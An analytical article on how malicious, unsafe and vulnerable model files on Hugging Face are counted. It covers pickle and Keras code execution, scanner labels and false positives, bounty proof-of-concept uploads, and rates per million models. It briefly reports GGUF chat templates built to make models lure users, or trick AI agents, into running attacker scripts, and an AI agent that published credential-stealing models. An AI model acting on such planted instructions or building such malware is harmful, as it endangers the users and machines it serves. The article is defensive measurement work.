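# Counts of malicious and vulnerable models on public model hubs

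## Model hubs and how a model file can run code

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload or download machine-learning models. Hugging Face is the largest. Some kinds of model file can run code on the computer that opens them, so a hub can also spread malware. Security companies and academics have been counting the dangerous uploads since about 2023, and the published figures for Hugging Face range from five malicious models to 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues". *4M Models Scanned*, an April 2025 progress report from Protect AI, a security firm that scans the hub's files, gives the larger figure. Most of the gap comes from differences in what people chose to count, which start with what a model file is and what a scanner looks for in it.

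A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a description of how to arrange them into a working network. Its maker saves these in one or more files and uploads them to a repository, which is one uploader's page for one model. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code, so a repository may hold every earlier version of each file. It may also hold the same weights in several formats. People often use a model without ever looking at its page. They write a line of code that names the repository, and a software library downloads and loads the files.

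Hugging Face is still growing fast. Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with over 18 million users. Huang gave these figures when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

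### Formats that carry code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the dominant library for building neural networks, uses it by default for model weights. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a stack of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object.

Most of those instructions do simple things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But to rebuild any kind of Python object, the format must also be able to fetch a function by name from the libraries on the machine and call it with arguments that the file supplies. A legitimate model file uses this to call, for example, the PyTorch routine that turns raw bytes into a grid of numbers. The format does not restrict files to such routines, so a pickle can also call Python functions that pass a command to the operating system or run a piece of text as a program.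 The attacker's code, or payload, then runs while the model loads, with whatever access the person loading it has, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about untrusted pickles back to 2011. It also lists payloads that researchers have found in pickles on Hugging Face. Some record details of the victim's machine, some steal credentials, and others open a reverse shell, which is a connection back to the attacker that lets them run commands on the victim's computer.

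Keras, another library for building neural networks, also allows model files to run code, but through a different mechanism. A Keras model is a sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The layers are usually standard types built into the library, but a Lambda layer can contain any Python function the model's author writes. Keras saves the compiled function in the model file, and the function runs on the downloader's machine. JFrog (2025), a software security company, notes that TensorFlow models, which include Keras models, can run code either when they are loaded or later, when they make a prediction. Many legitimate models use Lambda layers, so an analyst can conclude little from finding one without reading its function.

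Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file stores weights and very little else. The program that reads it copies numbers into memory without executing any instructions from the file, so an attacker has nowhere to put a payload. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits. Hugging Face now advises users to prefer safetensors and to keep pickle files out of production systems.

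A file that stores only numbers doesn't describe the network, so the description has to come from somewhere else. For a common design, the loading library already contains it. For a new one, such as a network with an unusual attention mechanism, the author has to supply Python files alongside the weights. The user then sets an option, named `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and the library downloads those files and runs them. This code has ordinary access to the machine, and it can accompany weights in even the safest formats. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, searched 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories for such code and found it in 36,697, or 1.74%. New repositories of this kind rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Much of that rise presumably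 reflects the growth of the hub itself, but a count that covers only pickle files still leaves out a route that more uploaders use each year.

GGUF is harder to classify. It is a format for running language models on one's own computer, dating from August 2023. Security researchers generally group it with safetensors as a format that holds data rather than instructions, but JFrog includes it among the formats that can lead to code execution, at the prediction stage. The two views are compatible because a GGUF file can contain a template as well as weights. The template is a short text with placeholders that turns a conversation into the form the model expects, and a program that processes it carelessly may run code an attacker wrote there. Opening the file does not itself run code, so the weakness is in the software that uses it.

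### How common pickle still is

The most recent survey is in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a new pickle scanner. The survey covers the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The researchers searched these for file types that may contain pickle, used Hugging Face's scan results where available, and tested the remaining files themselves. They found pickle in 929 repositories (9.3%). Those repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, so counting files instead of repositories gives a number about ten times larger.

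Kellas and colleagues had earlier found pickle in a far higher share of popular repositories, 44.9% in March 2025, using almost the same popularity threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues looked only at those less than a year old. The methods also differ, since Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension alone. Together, the figures suggest that most new popular models avoid pickle, while many older ones still use it.

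Old pickle files are slow to disappear, partly because developers rarely delete them when they convert a model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files after using Hugging Face's tool to convert them to safetensors. Counting the repositories that contain pickle files therefore overstates how often people load them. In the March 2025 data, these repositories had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy. Repositories with only pickle files still accounted for more than 400 million.

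PyTorch has made loading a pickle less dangerous. Since version 2.6, its default loader has allowed only a short list of known functions. But harmless models sometimes need functions outside the list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off so that their users' models keep working.

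### Malicious models, unsafe formats and vulnerable libraries

Headlines about "dangerous models" tend to merge three situations that have different causes and call for different remedies.

A malicious model contains a payload that somebody built to do harm, and the remedy is to remove the model from the hub. A model in an unsafe format could contain a payload, but need not. Almost all of the 9,544 pickle files in the DITTO survey are presumably ordinary models whose makers used PyTorch's default setting, and the sensible remedy is to convert them to safetensors. A vulnerable library has a flaw in the code that loads or serves models, and the flaw can exist even if nobody has uploaded a malicious model. The library's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix.

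Keras shows how easily the last of these gets confused with the others. Lambda layers are an intended feature of Keras. In 2025, though, a bounty hunter reported a flaw, now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-1550, that let a specially made model run code despite Keras's added protections. According to Protect AI, its scanner was already flagging affected models on Hugging Face before the flaw became public. One discovery can therefore appear both as an entry in a list of library vulnerabilities and as a batch of flagged models on a hub.

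The terms used in research papers do not always separate attacks from ordinary files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studies 16,977 "vulnerable models", meaning models that Protect AI's public database flags. Some of these may be attacks, and others may be standard pickle files that call a function that someone has listed as unsafe. The flag alone does not show which.

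A model can also be "dangerous" in a fourth sense, because of what people might do with its answers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 with their safety filters removed, so that they will help with requests the original models would refuse. Such a model may be safe to open, and counts of malicious files do not cover this danger.

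### What Hugging Face scans, and what the labels mean

Hugging Face checks uploads in several ways. It runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, on every file each time someone changes a repository. Cisco supplies an updated version of the engine with detection tailored to AI files. Antivirus programs look mainly for known malware, and the original ClamAV did not cover attacks through pickle, so Hugging Face added its own pickle scanner, PickleScan, developed with Microsoft. PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle without running them, extracts the names of the functions the file would fetch, and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous functions. Hugging Face displays the names beside the file and highlights the suspicious ones. It describes the lists as a best effort and the method as "not 100% foolproof".

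Two outside firms also scan models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's product Guardian, described in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation, has scanned the files in public repositories since October 2024. JFrog joined in March 2025. Its scanner is designed to check what embedded code does before raising an alert, because code inside model weights "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* entry for JFrog.

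Scanner labels are easy to misread and have changed over the years. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes a red flag for files that fetch functions likely to be malicious, and orange or grey flags for less worrying ones. By 2026, Qin and colleagues were recording the pickle results as "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". Protect AI and JFrog also use the label "suspicious". Roughly, "unsafe" means that a scanner found something on its list of dangerous functions, and "suspicious" means that the file can run code and the scanner has not determined the code's purpose. Protect AI takes the second approach with Guardian, which treats any ability to run arbitrary code as a risk, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent.

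That rule is a poor basis for counting attackers, though it is defensible for a cautious company deciding what to let onto its network. JFrog examined every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had labeled "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of the flags were false positives. Many came from `getattr`, a function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it, but the popular YOLO family of image-recognition models also uses it for routine reasons. The "suspicious" label was even broader. In March 2025 it covered more than 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and JFrog complained that users had learned to ignore it.

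JFrog sells a competing scanner, so its estimate of other scanners' false alarms deserves some caution. The DITTO survey is consistent with that estimate, though its sample is much smaller. Of 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. However, their sample contained only popular repositories, and a newly planted malicious file is unlikely to reach 1,000 downloads a month before somebody notices it. The result is therefore useful evidence about false alarms on widely used models, but weak evidence about flagged files in obscure repositories.

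Users can still download a flagged file. As of July 2026, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation says users will see a warning when a repository contains an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove the file, but it does not mention blocking downloads. The most popular of the 21 "unsafe" files was still downloaded about 600,000 times a month, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged text classifier that had more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 code repositories on GitHub. Because the flags are often wrong, automatic blocking would have made many harmless models unavailable.

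The same leniency gives real attacks time to be downloaded. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found a model containing a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. JFrog sells a gateway that blocks models it rates as high-risk, and Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian customers. Everyone else depends on a warning on the model's web page, which a person who loads the model with a line of code may never open.

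## Deciding which uploads count as malicious

After a scanner flags a model, an analyst or a more thorough program still has to extract the embedded code and work out what it does before deciding whether the model is malicious. Anyone counting attacks also has to ask who uploaded the model and why. Fewer models remain after each step, and published figures come from different steps.

### Counting flags

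The largest figures count models that scanners flagged. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports an early scan of more than 400,000 Hugging Face models with ModelScan, the company's free scanner, which checks for calls to dangerous functions and for features such as Keras Lambda layers. The scan found 3,354 models (about 0.8%) that could run code when somebody loaded or used them. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these (40%) as unsafe, and Protect AI concluded that the hub's own checks could give users a false sense of security.

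That criticism of the checks was fair, since they covered only pickle at the time. But while the 3,354 models could run code, Protect AI described only a few that seemed to have a hostile purpose. In one, a Lambda layer downloaded a program from a remote server and ran it. Protect AI learned this by decoding the layer with a scanner from its paid product. The free version flags any Lambda layer, whatever its function does.

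By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 issues across 51,700 models. That is nearly seven issues per flagged model, presumably because a repository can hold many files and versions that each trigger the same alert. The flagged models make up 3.7% of repositories if each is a separate repository, or 1.2% of versions if Protect AI was counting versions.

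Even the lower share is above the early scan's 0.8%, but this is poor evidence that attacks became more common. Protect AI had extended its scanner to more file formats in the meantime and added four detection modules since October 2024 alone. A new module can raise the total by flagging models that were already uploaded.

### From a flag to a payload

In March 2025, JFrog described how it decides whether a flagged model is malicious. Its scanner first finds the embedded code, as other scanners do. It then extracts the code, restores it to a readable form and converts it to a standard format, so that a program can check the arguments passed to each function as well as which functions appear. Finally, it discards cases with a harmless explanation, such as the routine use of `getattr` in YOLO models.

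JFrog used this process to find that more than 96% of "unsafe" flags were false positives. In its press release, JFrog (2025) used the same percentage for the share of other scanners' false positives that its own scanner eliminates. If a scanner flags 1,000 models and 960 of them are harmless, the first claim is that 96% of the flags are false positives. Under the second, JFrog's scanner would clear about 920 of those 960 models, leaving about 40 false positives alongside the 40 real threats. JFrog makes both claims in its longer article but explains what it analyzed only for the first.

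Ali and Case have since reached a similar result. They checked 10,000 Hugging Face models with four scanners that read files without executing them. The scanners together flagged 565 models, but manual review confirmed only eight as malicious, so nearly 99% of the flags were wrong. The combined total includes every scanner's false positives, and Ali and Case were promoting a rival method. Still, their result makes it hard to dismiss JFrog's figure as marketing.

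JFrog's 96% can't be used to estimate how many of Protect AI's 51,700 models were malicious, so the result of about 2,000 is unsupported. The percentage describes a different scanner, PickleScan, and only its "unsafe" label, whereas Protect AI's total covers many more formats and includes "suspicious" models. The two companies also define mistakes differently. Protect AI's rule ignores intent, so under it a flag on a harmless Lambda layer is correct. Protect AI's update doesn't break down the 51,700 by what the code was for.

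Scanners also miss malicious models. JFrog reported 25 that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified. It also described a model labeled "safe" that downloaded a second, malicious model as it loaded, which could be counted as one malicious model or two.

Qin and colleagues built the DITTO scanner to reduce both kinds of error. DITTO traces what a pickle would do without carrying out the risky steps, keeps the parts that involve unfamiliar functions, and asks a language model whether those parts look like ordinary model loading. On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign files, or 0.7%. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign files it managed to scan.

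### Judging what the code does

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from February 2024, reports around 100 malicious models, excluding false positives and counting only models with "real, harmful payloads". According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, about 95% of them used PyTorch and the rest used Keras, the two kinds of model that JFrog considered most dangerous and watched most closely. It also reports that around 20% opened a reverse shell and around 50% could hijack objects on the user's device. Object hijacking is more a technique than a harm, so the purpose of that half is unclear.

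JFrog focused on a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Its payload opened a reverse shell on Windows, Mac or Linux machines and connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggested an academic experiment. After the model disappeared, JFrog found the same payload elsewhere with different addresses. One copy was in a repository with a similar name, whose owner had warned on the page against downloading it. Users reported another model from that second account as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

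To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer for observing intruders, and stocked it with fake credentials and the software a data scientist would normally have. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. JFrog thought the uploaders might be researchers, but said researchers should not publish a working exploit that connects to a real address. The payload was dangerous, but it is still unknown whether anyone meant to use it.

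In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found much the same code by a different method. They loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment and recorded each model's calls to Python and the operating system. Their tracer flagged 86 files for actions such as opening a network connection or running a command. After reading the records, they cleared 72 of the files, which had only opened and closed a connection within the same computer.

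They judged the other 14 malicious. Nine opened reverse shells. Three opened a web browser and displayed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The researchers thought several of these looked like people trying out the technique.

The nine reverse shells used the same code with different addresses, and the version that Casey and colleagues printed is almost identical to baller423's. Both teams were searching Hugging Face in early 2024, so they probably found some of the same uploads, and their totals can't be added together.

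Ali and Case's system also runs each model, and it reports only those that carry out a harmful action. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, about 390 per million. They found none among 40,000 models from two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle. Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged only six of the 41.

This method can't detect a payload that fails to run. Ali and Case's system found five of the eight malicious models among the 10,000 they checked with other scanners, so their count of 41 probably misses some. But they count a fairly broad range of actions as harmful. One of the 41 models runs a standard command that normally just creates an empty file.

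### Who uploaded the model, and why

In its 2024 article, JFrog said that its 100 or so models contained real, harmful payloads, but also that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. Its example was a model that opens the calculator on a Mac. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If "most" refers to the 100 models, fewer than half came from attackers, and "harmful" can mean little more than that the code runs. If "most" refers to a wider group that JFrog had already filtered to get the 100, the count could stand as a count of harmful models.

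The article doesn't make clear which meaning JFrog intended, but the company's later usage favors the looser one. In March 2025, JFrog attributed "clear malicious intent" to a model that opens the Windows calculator. Its product documentation page *Detecting Malicious AI Models* uses another model from the same account as its example of a malicious package. According to the 2024 article, JFrog's research team had uploaded a model from that account.

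Blocking models that open a calculator makes sense, since an attacker could replace the calculator with any other command. But anyone estimating how often people attack Hugging Face users can't count JFrog's researchers as attackers.

Most confirmed malicious models now appear to be proof-of-concept uploads, which people post to show that an attack works. Of the 41 models in Ali and Case's study, 33 have names containing "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution). Three accounts posted 19 of the 41. Thirty-five had no recorded downloads when Ali and Case found them, and the most downloaded, with 192, had "bypass-poc" in its name. An attacker could use such a name to pass off a real attack as a demonstration, but the name would be unlikely to attract victims.

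Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the reverse shell that went undetected for three days. The other collected information about the machine and its user accounts and sent it to outside servers. Both have "test" in the name of the account or the repository, so even these may have been experiments. The researchers kept scanning until August 19, 2026, and found 105 more malicious models, including two more that they call real-world malware, for a total of four out of 146.

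Researchers also test scanners on sets that include harmless files. Ali and Case ran their system on 84 models that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious. Sixteen only printed text, and one had no payload. Qin and colleagues also found the mislabeled file with no payload, and used the other 83 in DITTO's benchmark. When they used GPT-4.1-nano as the judge instead of their usual language model, it failed to flag 24 of the 92 malicious files. They describe these 24 as obvious proofs of concept that did no actual harm. They still scored them as misses, though the judge would have been right under a definition based on harm.

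### Do bug bounties add to the count?

Bug bounties give people a reason to make these uploads. Huntr, a bounty program that Protect AI ran, offered money for ways to attack users through model files. Its page *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* lists rewards of up to $1,500 for pickle and $3,000 for other formats. Its *Participation Guidelines* call for a proof of concept that demonstrates the impact. Neither page includes instructions to post the proof of concept on Hugging Face, but the submission form is behind a login and may include them.

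At least some of the reviewing seems to go through the hub. *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc* contains a deliberately malicious file that emaadbs posted as a Huntr submission, with access limited to the program's scanner and review team. *Gated security PoC artifact* is another such submission and names the reviewer's account, "protectai-bot". *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, by 01data-ai, lists several of these repositories and notes that the workflow is working again after a period when the bot could not get access.

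Restricted repositories like these put almost nobody at risk, and an outside researcher can't download their files to count them. Bounty hunters who leave their repositories open can add to the totals. Huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* ranks evading the company's scanners among the high-value finds, which may explain why "bypass" is so common in Ali and Case's list. One name on the list also includes "mfv", Huntr's abbreviation for a model file vulnerability.

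None of this shows how many of the 41 came from Huntr, but the program is large enough that it could have affected the count. It received more than 200 reports about model files in roughly its first six months. If each report involved one public upload, the total would exceed any of the confirmed counts above. Huntr has since said it is moving from bounties to competitions, so a future fall in confirmed malicious models could just mean that fewer people were being paid to make them.

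### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare enough. Suppose 350 of every million models are malicious, slightly below the rate in Ali and Case's scan. Suppose also a scanner catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless models, as DITTO did on its benchmark. It would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million models, so just under 5% of its roughly 7,350 flags would be correct.

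More generally, if *p* is the share of models that are malicious and *f* is the share of harmless models that the scanner flags, a scanner that misses nothing is right in this fraction of its flags:

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

On DITTO's own benchmark, about 93% of the flags were correct, because nearly 9% of the files were malicious. With the same error rate, 5% of the scanner's flags would be correct on the imaginary hub. For half of its flags to be correct there, the scanner could flag at most 0.035% of harmless models, a twentieth of the benchmark rate.

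The 5% figure assumes that every model is a pickle file, the only format DITTO scans. If only a tenth of the million models contained pickle, and all 350 malicious ones were among them, there would be about 700 false alarms and a third of the flags would be right. Either way, a high share of wrong flags, such as JFrog's 96%, is weak evidence that a scanner is badly made.

Protect AI and JFrog both sell scanners, but Protect AI would rather flag too much than miss a disguised payload, while JFrog wants a scanner to show its evidence so that users keep trusting the warnings. Each company's figures also help its sales, because Protect AI's large totals make the hub look dangerous and the false-positive rate JFrog reports makes competing scanners look unreliable. JFrog's method is the better starting point for counting attacks, but it would need to leave out the models that open a calculator.

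## Turning the counts into a rate and a yearly series

Measuring whether attacks on Hugging Face are becoming more common requires counts that are comparable from year to year. They need to use the same definition of a malicious model, the same rule for researchers' demonstrations, and the same detection method. Each count also needs a clear period and a matching denominator, the number of models scanned. Without a denominator, a growing hub looks more dangerous even if the share of malicious uploads stays the same.

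A count can cover either everything present or found up to a given date (a stock) or what people added between two dates (a flow). A yearly series needs flows, but a new scanner usually produces a stock, because its first run picks up old uploads along with recent ones. If a company starts scanning in 2025, its first detections will be dated 2025, even if some of the models were uploaded in 2022.

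For a flow, the rate is

*m* / *N*

where *N* is the number of models that people uploaded during the period and *m* is the number of those same models that are malicious. Even a careful count of this kind has a bias. A model from December has had less time to arouse suspicion than one from January, so the latest months tend to look too clean. Any model that Hugging Face removes before the scan is missing altogether.

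### JFrog's annual figures

JFrog's yearly reports come closest to a series. *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (JFrog, 2025) describes a roughly 6.5-fold increase in malicious models on Hugging Face during 2024, but gives no starting number. JFrog's press release for the report (2025) calls it a 5-fold increase. The lower figure may come from rounding down, since a count that grows to 6.5 times its old size has increased by 5.5 times that size, but this is only a guess.

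A year later, JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gave a count of 495 malicious models on Hugging Face, with payloads that include reverse shells, credential theft and system commands. The report says Hugging Face had entered JFrog's tracked set "for the first time", which is odd because JFrog had already published a growth figure for it. For other sources of software, the report gives figures for two years. Malicious packages rose from 31,132 to 171,592 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and from 190 to 785 on RubyGems, the equivalent for Ruby. The report has no 2024 figure for Hugging Face.

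Whether the count rose or fell in 2025 depends on the missing base for the 2024 increase. Using the 6.5-fold figure, 495 models in 2025 is a decline if the base was above 76 and an increase otherwise. If the base was the roughly 100 malicious models that JFrog reported in February 2024, the 2024 count would be 650, and 495 would be a fall of nearly a quarter. The press release's multiple would instead give 500 for 2024, or almost no change. With a base of only 20 and a 6.5-fold rise, the 2024 count would be 130, and 495 would be almost four times as many.

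JFrog's count of 100 is a poor base for measuring a rise during 2024. JFrog published it two months into that year, and it covers whatever the company had found by then. The base should be the number of malicious models uploaded in 2023.

### Finding the denominator

JFrog also publishes the number of new Hugging Face packages each year, counting models and datasets together. The total was 19,021 in 2021, 79,470 in 2022, 345,279 in 2023 and 1,003,606 in 2024. The 2026 report gives 1.4 million for 2025, 41% more than the year before and over 70 times the 2021 total. If the share of malicious uploads had stayed constant, their number would also have grown more than 70-fold.

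New packages rose 2.9-fold between 2023 and 2024, so a 6.5-fold rise in malicious models would mean that their share of uploads slightly more than doubled, and a 5-fold rise would mean that it grew by about 70%. Both results assume that JFrog searched equally well in the two years. Hugging Face added JFrog's scanner in March 2025, so JFrog was probably still improving it in 2024, and a better scanner would find more malicious models even if uploaders behaved as before.

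For 2025, dividing 495 by 1.4 million gives about 350 malicious models per million new packages. This is a yearly rate only if people uploaded all 495 that year. JFrog writes that its report documents the models "in 2025" and that they "were detected in 2025", but gives no upload dates. If Hugging Face was new to JFrog's tracking, the 495 probably include some older models.

At the other extreme, the 495 could be a count across everything on the hub, regardless of upload date. JFrog's yearly totals from 2021 to 2025 add up to about 2.85 million packages, which would lower the rate to roughly 170 per million. Leaving out datasets would raise the rate. Hugging Face had about 3 million models and 500,000 datasets in September 2026, so roughly one package in seven may be a dataset. If that share was the same in 2025, and all 495 models were new, the rate would be about 410 per million new models.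 JFrog could narrow this range considerably by publishing the upload date of each model.

### Independent counts

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MalHug, a scanner that checks models and the scripts that load datasets. MalHug ran for a little over three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It scanned more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Excluding the scripts, which are not models, the rate is about 129 malicious models per million.

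The 91 models are best treated as a stock that had built up over several years, because MalHug scanned close to everything on the hub at the time. It covered 881,000 models and datasets, and JFrog's totals imply about 945,000 packages by mid-2024, assuming that uploads came at an even pace that year. The three months are how long the scanner ran and don't show when the models were uploaded, so multiplying 91 by four would not give a yearly figure.

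If JFrog's 495 are also a stock, the two results can be compared as rates. MalHug found about 100 malicious models per million models and datasets in 2024, and JFrog found about 170 per million at the end of 2025. The increase could be real, but two scanners with different rules could easily differ by that much on the same files, and nobody has published results from both on one set of uploads.

Ali and Case's 2026 scan has the best match between a count and its denominator, because the 41 malicious models came from the 105,000 new uploads they searched. It also provides a very short series from a single method. The 41 cover six weeks, and the researchers found another 105 in the next fifteen weeks, or about one a day in both periods. If they scanned new uploads at a steady rate throughout, there was no sign of growth that summer. Their rate of about 390 per million is close to JFrog's 350,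 but most of the models they found were demonstrations, and JFrog doesn't say how many of its 495 were.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest but also the narrowest scan, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan, done for the security project Malspark, found five malicious repositories from two uploaders, all containing GGUF models. Two of the models carried a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of the computer, and a template that made the model ask its user to run the command that unpacks the trojan. The other three had templates meant to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script.

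Five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories is a rate of 1.5 per million. But *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of those repositories held GGUF models, which raises the rate to 22 per million. The higher rate fits the inspection better because Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Dividing by all 3.27 million repositories counts millions of pickle, safetensors and other models as clean, though the tool was not built to check them. Models in other formats can also come with chat templates in separate files. If the scan covered those too, the rate for template attacks would need a larger denominator than the rate for hidden trojans.

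Düzgün's five are a snapshot of one day, and a snapshot depends heavily on how quickly Hugging Face removes things. By November 29 it had disabled all five repositories, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found. Someone who repeated the scan that day would have found none of them, although a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models. For a hub in a steady state, the relationship is:

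number present = uploads per day × average number of days online

Five malicious models on a given day could mean about 260 uploads a year if each stays up for a week, or ten a year if each stays up for six months. The two trojan models fall near the short end of that range, since their uploader posted them on November 22 and 24. With only five cases, one more person posting three models would have raised the count by 60%.

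The table sets these figures beside JFrog's and Protect AI's earlier ones. The rates are calculated from the published numbers.

| Published | Source | What the figure counts | Stock or flow | Denominator | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | JFrog | About 100 malicious models | Stock | None | None |
| 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | 91 malicious models | Stock, from a scan lasting three months | 705,000 models | 129 |
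| April 2025 | JFrog | A 6.5-fold rise (5-fold in the press release) | Flow, 2024 | About 1.0 million new packages | None, because there is no base |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | 51,700 flagged models | Stock | 1.41 million repositories | 36,700 |
| 2026 | JFrog | 495 malicious models | Unclear; detected in 2025 | 1.4 million new packages | About 350 if all were new |
| 2026 | Ali and Case | 41 malicious models | Flow, March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 105,000 new models | 390 |
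| November 2026 | Düzgün | 5 malicious GGUF models | Stock on November 26, 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 22 |

No two rows share a definition, a method and a type of period, so the last column doesn't show a reliable trend. The listed rate rises sharply in April 2025, when Protect AI counted flags, and then falls by more than 90% between Ali and Case's scan and Düzgün's in the same year.

### Counts and harm

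Even a perfect series of model counts would not measure damage, which is what most people care about. In its 2026 report, JFrog calls package count "the least useful measure of supply chain risk" and cites three npm campaigns from 2025. In the Qix attack, 25 packages led to more than 2.5 million compromised downloads. In the s1ngularity attack, eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The Big Red campaign published about 80,000 packages that had no direct payload for users, and JFrog suspects that it was a dry run.

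If JFrog's npm total includes all of Big Red, that one campaign accounts for nearly half of the malicious packages found in 2025 and more than half of the increase over 2024. Qix and s1ngularity together contributed 33 packages. Hugging Face's counts are much smaller, so a single busy uploader could easily double them.

Automated systems and attackers can inflate download counts, which otherwise seem like a better guide to harm. JFrog warns in the same report that one automated build system can fetch the same package thousands of times a day. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had more than 200,000 downloads (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) put the total at about 244,000 within 18 hours and reported suspicions that someone had inflated it to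 make the repository look trustworthy. The article also lists six related repositories, so this case adds either one or seven to a count of repositories. It might add nothing to a count of models that attack when loaded, because HiddenLayer's warning is for people who ran one of the repository's scripts.

Düzgün reports 2,428 downloads, which the article's title describes as more than 2,400 victims. As Düzgün explains, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The two trojan models account for 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Their uploader didn't add the instruction to start the trojan until November 26, so anyone who downloaded a model before then got the trojan without that instruction. Those who downloaded the later version still had to run the command themselves. The number of people whose computers were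 infected could be far below 2,428.

Three other campaigns from late 2026 would change a yearly count by very different amounts, depending on its rules.

In November an AI agent published fake models that stole credentials. JFrog discovered the case, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes it. Within 14 seconds of the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's credentials, including an API key and the password to its database. The account then changed its name and, about five hours after the leak, posted another model. This one contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. A repository count based on removal records could add 13, although some of the repositories may have held stolen data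 instead of a model. A count of campaigns would add one, and Düzgün's snapshot two days later could add none. If agents make publishing malware this easy, the number of malicious repositories could rise quickly while the number of people behind them hardly changes.

The campaign that imitated small Qwen2 language models earned its operator money. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. If a user allowed the library to run code supplied with the model, that code installed a cryptocurrency miner for the attacker. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's scanners missed the threat because the malicious code was ordinary Python rather than a known virus or a dangerous file format.

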